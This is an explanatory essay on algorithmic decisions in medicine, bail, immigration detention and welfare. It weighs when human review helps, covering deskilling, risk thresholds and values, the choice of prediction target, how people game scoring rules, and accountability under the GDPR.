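Some failures are almost impossible to detect one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false.

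A doctor can recognize a sepsis model's false alarm at the bedside, but she gets no alert when the model misses a case. If she diagnoses the sepsis herself, she may not count the case as a model error. A change in the patient population can be just as hard to notice, because each prediction may still look plausible. To detect either problem, a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients, and it can do this without having a doctor review each prediction.

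### A tool that stopped recommending release

A person who can recognize bad advice may still follow it if the organization wants her to. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk-assessment tool to advise officers whether to detain or release immigrants. On June 5, 2017, ICE changed the software so it could no longer recommend release, as a spokesman confirmed in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. The new version also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often and recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

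Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the sudden change to measure the tool's influence. Releases fell by about half, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. If officers had judged each case independently, they would have overridden the tool much more often and continued to release about as many people as before.

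Automation bias is only one possible explanation. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain, so they were willing to reject its advice, and many may have preferred detention anyway. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing With Impunity*, likewise conclude that officers' punitive use of detention defeated attempts at reform from above. Hausman points out that ICE officers answer to supervisors, while judges make bail decisions independently.

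The data can't separate trust in the tool from agreement with the policy or obedience to superiors. But Allegheny's managers had no reason to want the false zeros, while ICE's managers had chosen the change. A reviewer offers little protection against a deliberate change if the people who made it can overrule her.

### Passing selected cases to a person

A reviewer who checks every answer has many chances to spoil a correct one. In an approach called learning to defer, the system instead decides most cases itself and sends a person only those the person is more likely to get right. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention an early model that chooses whether to decide or defer based on both its own accuracy and the person's. They also cite a method for dividing diagnostic cases between machine and people that was more accurate than either alone.

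The following hypothetical example has 1,000 cases of three kinds.

| Kind of case | Number | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 850 | 833 | 765 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 74 | 65 |
| Unusual | 50 | 43 | 48 |

The model gets 950 cases right and the person would get 878. If the system passes only the unusual cases to the person, the total rises to 955. Passing the ambiguous cases to the person would lower the total to 941, because the model does worst on those cases but the person does even worse. The system therefore has to estimate the person's accuracy as well as its own.

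To learn which cases to leave to people, an algorithm needs past cases with known outcomes and judgments that people made without its help. The recorded data must also distinguish the cases in which people do better, and a difference between their predictions and the algorithm's isn't enough for that. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of reoffending in which online workers' predictions differed systematically from those of a commercial risk score, but the researchers could not use the differences to improve the predictions. People must also remain about as accurate as they were in the past cases, even though they now see a different mix.

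These requirements make learning to defer much more suitable for known weaknesses than for new failures. In Allegheny County, the model treated the false zeros as real data. A deferral rule that used the same inputs could have kept a child's case from the worker who would have corrected it.

The people affected by a model's decisions can also help select cases for review. Suppose a website's model removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If users appeal 60 percent of the wrong removals and 10 percent of the correct ones, a reviewer receives 30 wrong removals and 95 correct ones. To improve accuracy, she needs to be only about 3.2 times as likely to overturn a wrong removal as a correct one, compared with 19 times if she reviewed all 1,000 removals. But appeals against removal won't reveal harmful posts that the model left up, or mistakes that users didn't contest.

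### Does the skill to catch errors last?

The Allegheny workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started afterwards would be as good at catching wrong scores. Experienced workers could also lose skill if they rely on a tool for years, a loss researchers call deskilling.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4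 percent of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months after.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the colonoscopies performed with AI, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Deskilling could explain both declines only if the AI failed to make up for the lost skill, so patients with fewer adenomas would be a simpler explanation.

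Budzyń and colleagues found a similar decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. In a later reply to critics, they described the study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

Two other studies did not find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

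| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. However, the plausible range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so a loss almost as large as the decline in Poland is still possible. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analyzed 4,712 patients at a center with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years.

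Some evidence suggests that people who use AI from the start may not learn to find errors. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. The trial covered only one task, so it shows that the AI group learned less from it, not that they lost existing skills. The article also reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

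In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably spend less effort on tasks AI does well, as long as they keep the skills they need when it fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and measuring performance both with and without it.

Practice without AI maintains a doctor's ability to find adenomas herself, but she also needs to recognize the AI's mistakes while using it. A hospital could test this second skill on old cases with known outcomes by adding some wrong AI answers and counting how many right and wrong answers each doctor overturns. The wrong answers should be rare, as they are in everyday use, because a doctor who expects many errors may check more carefully than usual.

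## What is left for people to decide once the prediction is made?

Even if a model's risk estimates were as good as anyone could make them, a court would still have to decide what to do with a defendant who has a 30 percent risk of committing a new crime. That decision depends on how bad the crime would be and how bad it is to jail someone who would not have committed one.

### From a risk to a decision

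Let *p* be the predicted risk. Let F be the harm of a false alarm, which here means jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and M the harm of a miss, which means releasing someone who then commits a crime. Jailing the defendant does an expected harm of (1 − *p*)F, and releasing him does an expected harm of *p*M. Jailing is the less harmful choice when *p*M is larger than (1 − *p*)F, which is the same as

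*p* > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on how bad the two mistakes are compared with each other. (The loss ratio in the Dane County trial was F divided by M.)

| Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Decision at a risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | release |
| Twice as bad | 33% | release |
| Three times as bad | 25% | jail |
| Nine times as bad | 10% | jail |

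Two judges can both accept that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of committing a new crime if released, and still decide differently. One thinks a new crime is twice as bad as a needless stay in jail, so she releases the defendant. The other thinks it is three times as bad, so he jails the defendant. Better data might move the estimate to 5 percent or 90 percent, and then they would agree. While it stays at 30 percent, they can settle their disagreement only by arguing about values.

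Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the example of a bank that checks card payments. The bank approves a payment it knows is genuine and refuses one it knows is fraudulent. When it is unsure, and only then, it needs to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer or by paying a thief.

### The harm of a month in jail

American courts may detain a defendant before trial when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" his interest in liberty, but the law does not specify how to compare the two. Stevenson and Mayson tried to do so with a survey in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. They asked people whether they would rather, for example, spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an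 aggravated assault. The answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

Jail also harms a defendant who would have committed a crime. Stevenson and Mayson argue that courts must count that harm in full, because the law prohibits punishment before trial. On this view, the harm of a miss is the harm of the crime minus the harm of the jail time that release spares the defendant. Putting this into the formula gives a simpler threshold:

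*p* > harm of detention / harm of the crime

The median respondent's values justify jailing someone for a month to prevent an aggravated assault only if the assault is otherwise certain. No existing tool can predict an assault with anything close to certainty. In studies of COMPAS, a widely used risk score, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5 percent chance of arrest for a violent offense within a month. At that rate, a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month each to prevent one violent offense.

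The survey answers were hypothetical, and arrests undercount crimes. Some violent crimes are also far worse than an aggravated assault. But corrections for these problems would have to be very large to justify detaining everyone in a group with a risk of 2.5 percent. Stevenson and Mayson left out indirect harms, such as fear in the community and the cost to the state, which they expect from both detention and release.

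Some people reject the whole calculation because they think the state may never lock up a responsible adult only to prevent a future crime. Others would give an arrested person's welfare less weight than a victim's because they think he probably helped create the danger. Stevenson and Mayson reply that this view is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, though they admit the intuition is strong. More accurate predictions would not resolve either dispute.

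### Outcomes the algorithm leaves out

A decision-maker may also care about outcomes that the algorithm doesn't predict. Suppose a judge releases a man who often misses court dates and jails one who seldom does but has threatened his wife. If researchers count only missed court dates, the judge seems to have ranked the two men badly. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. An algorithm can appear better than a person because the comparison covers only part of what the person was rightly trying to achieve.

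The New York algorithm predicted only missed court dates, so the researchers checked whether the judges did better on other outcomes. When a simulation released the same share of defendants as the judges but chose those with the lowest predicted risk of missing court, new arrests fell by 11 percent, arrests for violent crimes by 15 percent, and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13 percent. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes would have cut arrests for them by 57 percent while still doing better than the judges on missed court dates. A special concern about violence therefore doesn't explain the judges' choices.

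Racial equity doesn't explain them either. Members of minority groups made up 88.9 percent of the people in jail under the judges' decisions and 90.1 percent under the algorithm, which had no data on race. The researchers then ranked each group separately and stopped detaining Black and Hispanic defendants once the algorithm had jailed as many of them as the judges had. This kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. When they required a smaller minority share than under the judges, the algorithm still led to fewer missed dates.

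The New York data did not include defendants' jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment for indirect evidence. In that experiment, which covered 1,920 cases in Philadelphia, a random half of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Their decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing several aims well would have ignored advice based on risk alone. This is the weakest of their tests. The judges may have followed the advice because the guidelines were official, much as immigration officers went along with software that had stopped recommending release.

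The outcomes that an algorithm leaves out matter more in some decisions than in others. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, point out that a bail judge is supposed to consider mainly whether the defendant will flee or offend. A sentencing judge also considers remorse, culpability and what the offender deserves. A prediction of reoffending therefore covers most of what matters for bail but only part of what matters for a sentence.

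### Choosing what to predict

People have to choose which outcome an algorithm predicts before it can score anyone. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for programs offering extra nurses and appointments. The programs were for people with complex medical needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3 percent were automatically considered for the programs.

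The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. In the simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

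The researchers then trained new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the target.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

A program meant to save money might reasonably use a model that predicts patients' costs, while one meant to help the sickest should use a model that predicts illness. Data cannot determine which purpose a program should have, so choosing what to predict is a value judgment, which developers make before any patient is scored.

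A doctor who reviews patients one at a time may not be able to undo that choice of target. Doctors had a say in who joined the program, and 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9 percent. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so the doctors may have had limited room to act. Still, changing the target would have done far more than their review did. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. The new target reduced the bias by 86 percent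 on one measure.

Illness is an imperfect target too, since a count of diagnosed conditions misses disease in people who rarely see a doctor. The sickest patients are also not always the ones extra care would help most. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with someone who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella decision needs only a forecast, but the rain dance decision depends on whether dancing causes rain. A hospital that wants to know which patients its program would help has to study the program's effects as well as who is likely to become ill.

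### The case for dividing the work

If predictions and values are separate parts of a decision, an organization could get each from the best source. Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" narrowly, to mean working out how good or bad each possible result would be. They assume that only people can do this, because the preferences are people's own. An algorithm may estimate that a mass in a patient's liver has a 33 percent chance of being malignant, but somebody still has to decide how bad an unnecessary invasive examination would be compared with a missed cancer.

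Ludwig and Mullainathan add that people can adjust an algorithm's thresholds openly, which is much harder to do with the habits of hundreds of judges. Their research center helped build a new risk tool that New York City began using in November 2019. The city government set the thresholds, using estimates of how many more people judges could release without increasing the rate of missed court dates. It chose to use the better predictions to release more people rather than to reduce missed court dates. The old tool had recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants, and the new one did so for about 84 percent of both.

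The judges still made the decisions, and their release rate was 3 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. They may have known relevant facts, held different values or been biased, but their decisions alone don't show which.

### Values that depend on the case

Dividing the work is harder if the right values differ from one defendant to the next. Suppose a court treats a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is 25 percent. A woman with a 30 percent risk has two small children and nobody else to look after them. The judge thinks this makes a needless stay in jail twice as harmful as usual. F rises from 1 to 2 while M stays at 3, so the threshold for her rises to 2/5, or 40 percent. The judge accepts the 30 percent estimate but overrides the court's recommendation and releases her.

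A court could write an exception for sole carers into its rule, but it could not list every such circumstance. These circumstances resemble Meehl's broken legs, except that they change how much a mistake matters, not how likely it is. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it is worth working out the best action in advance for common situations, so that a machine can handle them. Where no reliable prediction exists, a machine can apply a default. People are most useful in situations that an algorithm can recognize but that are too rare for anyone to have planned for. The economists offer this as speculation, but it is a reason to leave some valuations until a case arises.

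People may also not know how much a result matters to them until they have experienced it. In *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat the value of a result as something a decision-maker can learn through experience. For example, a hospital that sets the threshold for a new alarm may not know how disruptive a false alarm is until its nurses have answered a few hundred. This is a good reason to review the threshold regularly, but not to let each nurse choose her own.

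A score can also change how people weigh a case. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, some with an estimated risk of reoffending and some without.

| Defendant in the description | Chance of incarceration without the risk estimate | With the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
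| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

The risk estimates made the judges more lenient toward affluent defendants and harsher toward poor ones. Perhaps thinking about risk led judges who had seen poverty as a reason for sympathy to see it as a sign of danger. The experiment used written descriptions, and its results don't show whether the judges' values changed or their beliefs about risk did. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a judge's values stay fixed when an algorithm informs her about the facts. A court that wants a judge's view of how much jail would harm a defendant could ask for it before showing her the score.

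### One public threshold or a choice in each case

When each judge chooses their own threshold, defendants with the same risk get different treatment. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Kleinberg and colleagues roughly and conservatively estimated the threshold at about 40 percent for the second most lenient fifth and 31 percent for the strictest. If the judges knew these risks, the formula implies that the more lenient of these two groups treated a missed court date as about 1.5 times as bad as a needless stay in jail, and the strictest as about 2.3 times as bad. But New York's judges often misjudged risk, so their decisions are poor evidence of their values.

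Decisions can also vary for reasons nobody would defend. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. In another study, immigration judges were 7 percent less likely to rule for an applicant when it was 10 degrees hotter outside.

A legislature or court that sets one public threshold removes this noise from value judgments, just as a formula removes it from predictions, but it doesn't remove bias. If the threshold is too low, every court that applies it will jail too many people, whereas under the old system a defendant might have met a lenient judge. A public threshold makes the error easier to find and correct, though, because people can see the number and argue about it.

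*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* considers a definition of justice that includes both equal treatment before the law and equality based on recognizing differences. Applying a single threshold to everyone serves equal treatment, but it can't account for a woman's two children unless someone foresaw her situation. A judge with discretion can show her mercy, but another judge with the same discretion may jail a woman in the same position or treat some other defendant more harshly than the rule would.

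A court can keep some consistency and some discretion by setting a public threshold and letting judges depart from it if they give a reason related to the harm that jail or a crime would cause. If many judges give the same reason, such as that the defendant cares for small children, the court can add it to the rule so that every defendant in that position benefits. Mercy would then depend less on which judge is on duty, and judges could still respond to circumstances that nobody had foreseen.

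### Values and the risk estimate

None of this gives the judge a reason to change the 30 percent. She can release the mother without writing down a risk of 20 percent to justify it. If she does write 20 percent, an officer who later uses the figure to decide how closely to supervise the mother will be relying on a number the judge didn't believe. The court will also be unable to check the judge's real estimates against what defendants go on to do.

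Some facts bear on both a defendant's risk and the harm that jail would do him. A steady job may make him less likely to flee, and it also gives him more to lose in jail. The judge should record these as two separate claims. Her claim about his risk is a prediction and needs the same evidence as any other claim to private information, but the harm to him could justify his release even if she predicts no better than chance.

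If a decision requires human values, people must also decide whose values should count. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, judges are legally supposed to consider a defendant's job and family only as far as they help predict risk. In that case, a judge who releases a mother for her children's sake is making a choice that the legislature has not given to judges. In medicine, the patient with the liver mass has a better claim than the radiologist to decide how much risk of a missed cancer to accept, although the radiologist knows far more about scans.

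Values don't justify every override. Many of New York's judges jailed low-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones, and differences in how much risk judges will accept can't explain that. A special concern for parents, for instance, could explain it. But a judge who claims such a concern can state it beforehand, and the court can then check whether the low-risk defendants she jailed were mostly people without children.

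## Does human discretion protect a score from gaming?

A court that publishes its threshold lets people debate it, but also shows defendants what to aim for. When something people want depends on a score, they may change the facts it counts without changing what those facts were meant to indicate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Some defenders of human judgment argue that a judge is harder to game because nobody knows exactly what she will look at.

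### How a known rule loses accuracy

Suppose a lender notices that people who make at least 20 phone calls a week usually repay their loans. Of 100 applicants, 50 would repay and 50 would default. Forty of the first group make that many calls, compared with 10 of the second. If the lender approves everyone who makes at least 20 calls and rejects the rest, it makes the right decision on 80 of the 100 applicants.

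Then applicants learn the rule, and half of those below the cutoff make extra calls. They include 5 people who would repay and 20 who would not. The lender now approves 45 good borrowers and 30 bad ones, so it is right only 65 times. The extra calls have not made anyone more likely to repay. (A student who studies for an exam is also responding to a rule, but she learns something, so her higher mark may still be accurate.)

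*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. The Contestant knows the rule and changes her data if acceptance is worth more to her than what she gives up to make the change. The Jury looks for the rule that is most accurate after people have responded to it.

In the lending example, suppose instead that everyone would make up to 15 extra calls to get a loan. The lender can raise the cutoff from 20 calls to 35. People who normally make 20 or more will add any calls they need to reach 35, and the rest won't bother because they would need more than 15. The lender is again right 80 times, though many good borrowers now waste time on extra calls.

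This solution works because extra calls are equally hard for everyone to make. The best rule is much harder to find when a score uses many facts and some people can change them more easily than others. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general problem as computationally intractable, although Hardt and colleagues show how to get close to the best rule under one natural class of assumptions about how hard the facts are to change.

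### Why a rule should underuse data that people can fake

Some applicants have free minutes and can easily make 30 extra calls. A high number of calls may then reflect skill at gaming rather than reliability. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze this problem with a simple equation:

observed data = natural level + weight × gaming ability

The natural level is what the designer wants to know, and the weight is how strongly her decision depends on the data. A higher weight gives people more reason to inflate their data, which makes the data less informative.

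In their example, a designer who ignores gaming uses a weight of 1. If she keeps refitting the rule to new data, she may settle on 0.7, the best weight for the data people produce in response to that rule. But an even lower weight, such as 0.6, gives more accurate decisions. The next table shows the errors, assuming that natural levels have a variance of 1, gaming ability has a variance of 0.87, and the two are unrelated.

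| Weight used | Best weight for the data it produces | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0 (data ignored) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the weight is near 0.7, cutting it slightly barely worsens the use of the existing data but immediately reduces gaming. Most of the improvement in this example comes from accounting for gaming at all, and the final cut from 0.7 to 0.6 adds only a little.

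The designer also has to stick to the lower weight. Once she uses 0.6, people game less and the data improve, so she will be tempted to raise the weight to 0.76, which would bring the gaming back. This is a problem for the argument for discretion, because a judge who makes the best use of the evidence in each case will raise the weight too, whereas a fixed rule can keep it low.

### Officials who change the inputs

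In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on interviews about their housing, utilities, education and household. Local governments ran the interviews and processed the answers. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. Sometime after July 1997, the national government gave local officials the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet.

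In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined records for about 18 million people. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. Ordinary household surveys, in which people had nothing to gain from looking poor, showed no such gap.

Individual applicants probably did not cause most of the cheating. On a single day, one municipality recorded the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of exactly 31, for about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods. Nationwide, the recorded scores usually matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had mostly falsified answers rather than final scores. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

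The gap was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that politicians were using the program to win votes. Before the formula's release, they had already exploited the program in a different way, through local governments' discretion over when to interview people. Interviews increased around elections, at a time when many residents still believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

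Staff may also alter a score because they disagree with it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in the United States, most of them in Virginia, where officers question defendants in jail and fill in a risk score. Two officers at the same agency defined employment differently, one requiring 20 hours of work a week and the other 30. Another officer said of defendants on the borderline for a release recommendation, "I will go back and play with it." The officer changed the answers about employment or drug abuse to see whether the recommendation flipped, and kept the change if it seemed legitimate.

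State guidelines limit officers to overriding 15 percent of recommendations, but an officer who changes an answer doesn't need a formal override. Some of these changes may correct mistakes, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did when their scores were wrong. The report to the judge generally includes both the answers and the recommendation, but an answer alone doesn't show whether the officer changed it to correct a mistake or to do a favor.

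### A rule designed to withstand gaming

Many lenders in Kenya use phone data to decide how much people can borrow. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones. In some weeks, the app paid participants to change one behavior, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent. Their responses showed how hard each behavior was to fake. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and the people best at gaming found it about 2.5 times as easy as the people worst at it.

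The researchers then paid participants if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. A standard rule gave the most weight to the behaviors that had best predicted income before anyone had a reason to fake them. A "strategy-robust" rule also considered how hard each behavior was to fake. In the researchers' model, a person changes each behavior by its weight divided by the difficulty of changing it, which gives the following predictions for a typical participant.

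| Behavior | Standard rule: cents per action | Predicted weekly change | Robust rule: cents per action | Predicted weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.63 | +1.1 | +0.54 | +0.9 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.40 | −11.3 | −0.11 | −3.1 |
| Incoming texts | +0.07 | +1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | −2.1 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters. In a later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), showing participants the standard rule made it 23 percent less accurate, while showing them the robust rule reduced that rule's accuracy by 9.3 percent. The second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 percent.

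Neither rule predicted income well, since phone use explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income between people. The experiment is therefore better evidence about limiting the damage from gaming than about measuring income. It shows that a designer can publish a rule and still limit that damage without having a person review each case.

### Is a judge harder to game?

A defendant can learn which answers earn points on a form, but it is harder to learn what will sway a judge who considers facts not on the form and weighs them differently from case to case. She may also notice that a story sounds rehearsed or that a document doesn't fit the rest of the file, which would give her information about the gaming that the score lacks. But these advantages justify her discretion only if she does better than other defenses against gaming.

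An organization can keep its rule secret to make gaming harder. In Kenya, participants who were told to act like high earners, without seeing the rule, tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, which was the opposite of what high earners did. Their changes were too uncertain to rule out chance, however. Secrecy helps less when people can guess which answers are useful. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the formula secret. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012), in *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, found no visible bunching at the new cutoffs in Bogotá. But by comparing people's answers with their answers to similar questions in another survey, they estimated that about 17 percent of the households receiving subsidized insurance had got in by distorting their answers. People could guess that looking poor would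 help without seeing the formula, just as defendants can guess that they should look sorry without knowing a judge's private habits.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that secrecy can also cause errors. Suppose the lender sets its cutoff at 35 calls because it expects good borrowers to make up to 15 extra calls, but keeps the cutoff secret. If applicants guess that it is 30, those who normally make 20 to 29 calls will stop at 30, and those who already make 30 to 34 will add none. The lender will then reject both groups, though it meant to accept them.

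Random decisions are another defense, and they don't require secrecy. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that noise can remove the incentive to manipulate. Suppose a lender replaces a fixed cutoff with a lottery in which each extra call raises an applicant's chance of getting a loan by 2 percentage points. If the loan is worth the effort of 15 calls to her, the better chance is worth only 0.3 of a call, so she has no reason to make it. The drawback is that chance decides some cases. An unpredictable judge may discourage gaming in the same way, but a lottery's odds are known and don't depend on whether someone dislikes the applicant.

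Frequent retraining can adapt a rule to gaming, much as a judge might adapt, but it worked slowly in a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how standard methods can fail. The standard rule's squared error rose from 0.27 before people gamed it to 3,961 afterwards. Retraining on all past data reduced the error to 626 after one round and 4.4 after three, but it took about a thousand rounds to get close to the robust rule's 1.94. Retraining only on the latest data never settled down, because the rule kept switching between high and low weights on the easiest behavior to fake. A judge who recognizes a trick at once might adapt faster, but she also needs to find out when someone has fooled her.

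Audits and inputs that are hard to fake deal with the problem more directly. An inspector can check a family's house more easily than its stated income, but families can hide even visible possessions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning them by 16 percent in a later survey. They also cite research on a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile, where stricter enforcement could teach vendors how to evade inspectors. Auditors should therefore vary what they check and when. In Colombia, manipulation was slightly less common in places with more newspaper readers or more community organizations, but those links were weak.

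### People can be gamed too

Someone who can't change a score may try to influence the person who uses it, which doesn't require knowing the formula. A lawyer can coach a client on what to wear and how to express regret. One of the people Riley interviewed described a head of pretrial services who brought cake to judges' meetings and found a way to add her supervisors' written accounts to the documents judges read. Other officers described uncomfortable encounters with prosecutors who blamed them for the tool's recommendations. Some recommended against release in rape or child abuse cases because they feared public backlash or blame for a later crime.

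Influence over a person can also be harder to detect. Camacho and Conover could recalculate Colombia's scores, compare them with household surveys and look for a suspicious gap at 47. If a judge releases a few more defendants because she likes their lawyer, there is no formula to recalculate, and each decision may look reasonable by itself.

None of these studies compares how much accuracy a score and a person lose when people try to influence them. Researchers could test this by adapting the Kenyan experiment. They could pay some participants to get a published rule to classify them as high earners and others to convince an interviewer that they are, then check both sets of results against the participants' real incomes. The test would have to run for many rounds, with participants free to share what worked, because an interviewer who is hard to fool at first might become easier to fool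 with practice, just as lawyers who appear before the same judge every week have years to learn what persuades her.

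## Does a human decision-maker make anyone accountable?

If a persuasive lawyer sways a judge, a higher court can ask her to explain her decision. Many people want a human decision-maker for this reason, whatever the effect on accuracy. But accountability can mean several things, and one person is rarely accountable in every sense.

### Four kinds of accountability

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness, had supplied negative information about her. Someone in her position might want any of four things:

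- a person who must give reasons for the refusal
- a person who can hear her side and reverse the decision
- a person who bears the blame if the refusal was wrong
- a person with the power to change the scoring, so that the same mistake doesn't happen again

A loan officer can listen to a rejected applicant and perhaps reverse the decision, but usually doesn't know how her score was calculated and can't change the score. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated OQ's score, but gave her only the score and a broad outline of the method, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

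### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

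An organization cannot take a decision outside Article 22 just by having an employee approve the automated result. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it generally lacks the information. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

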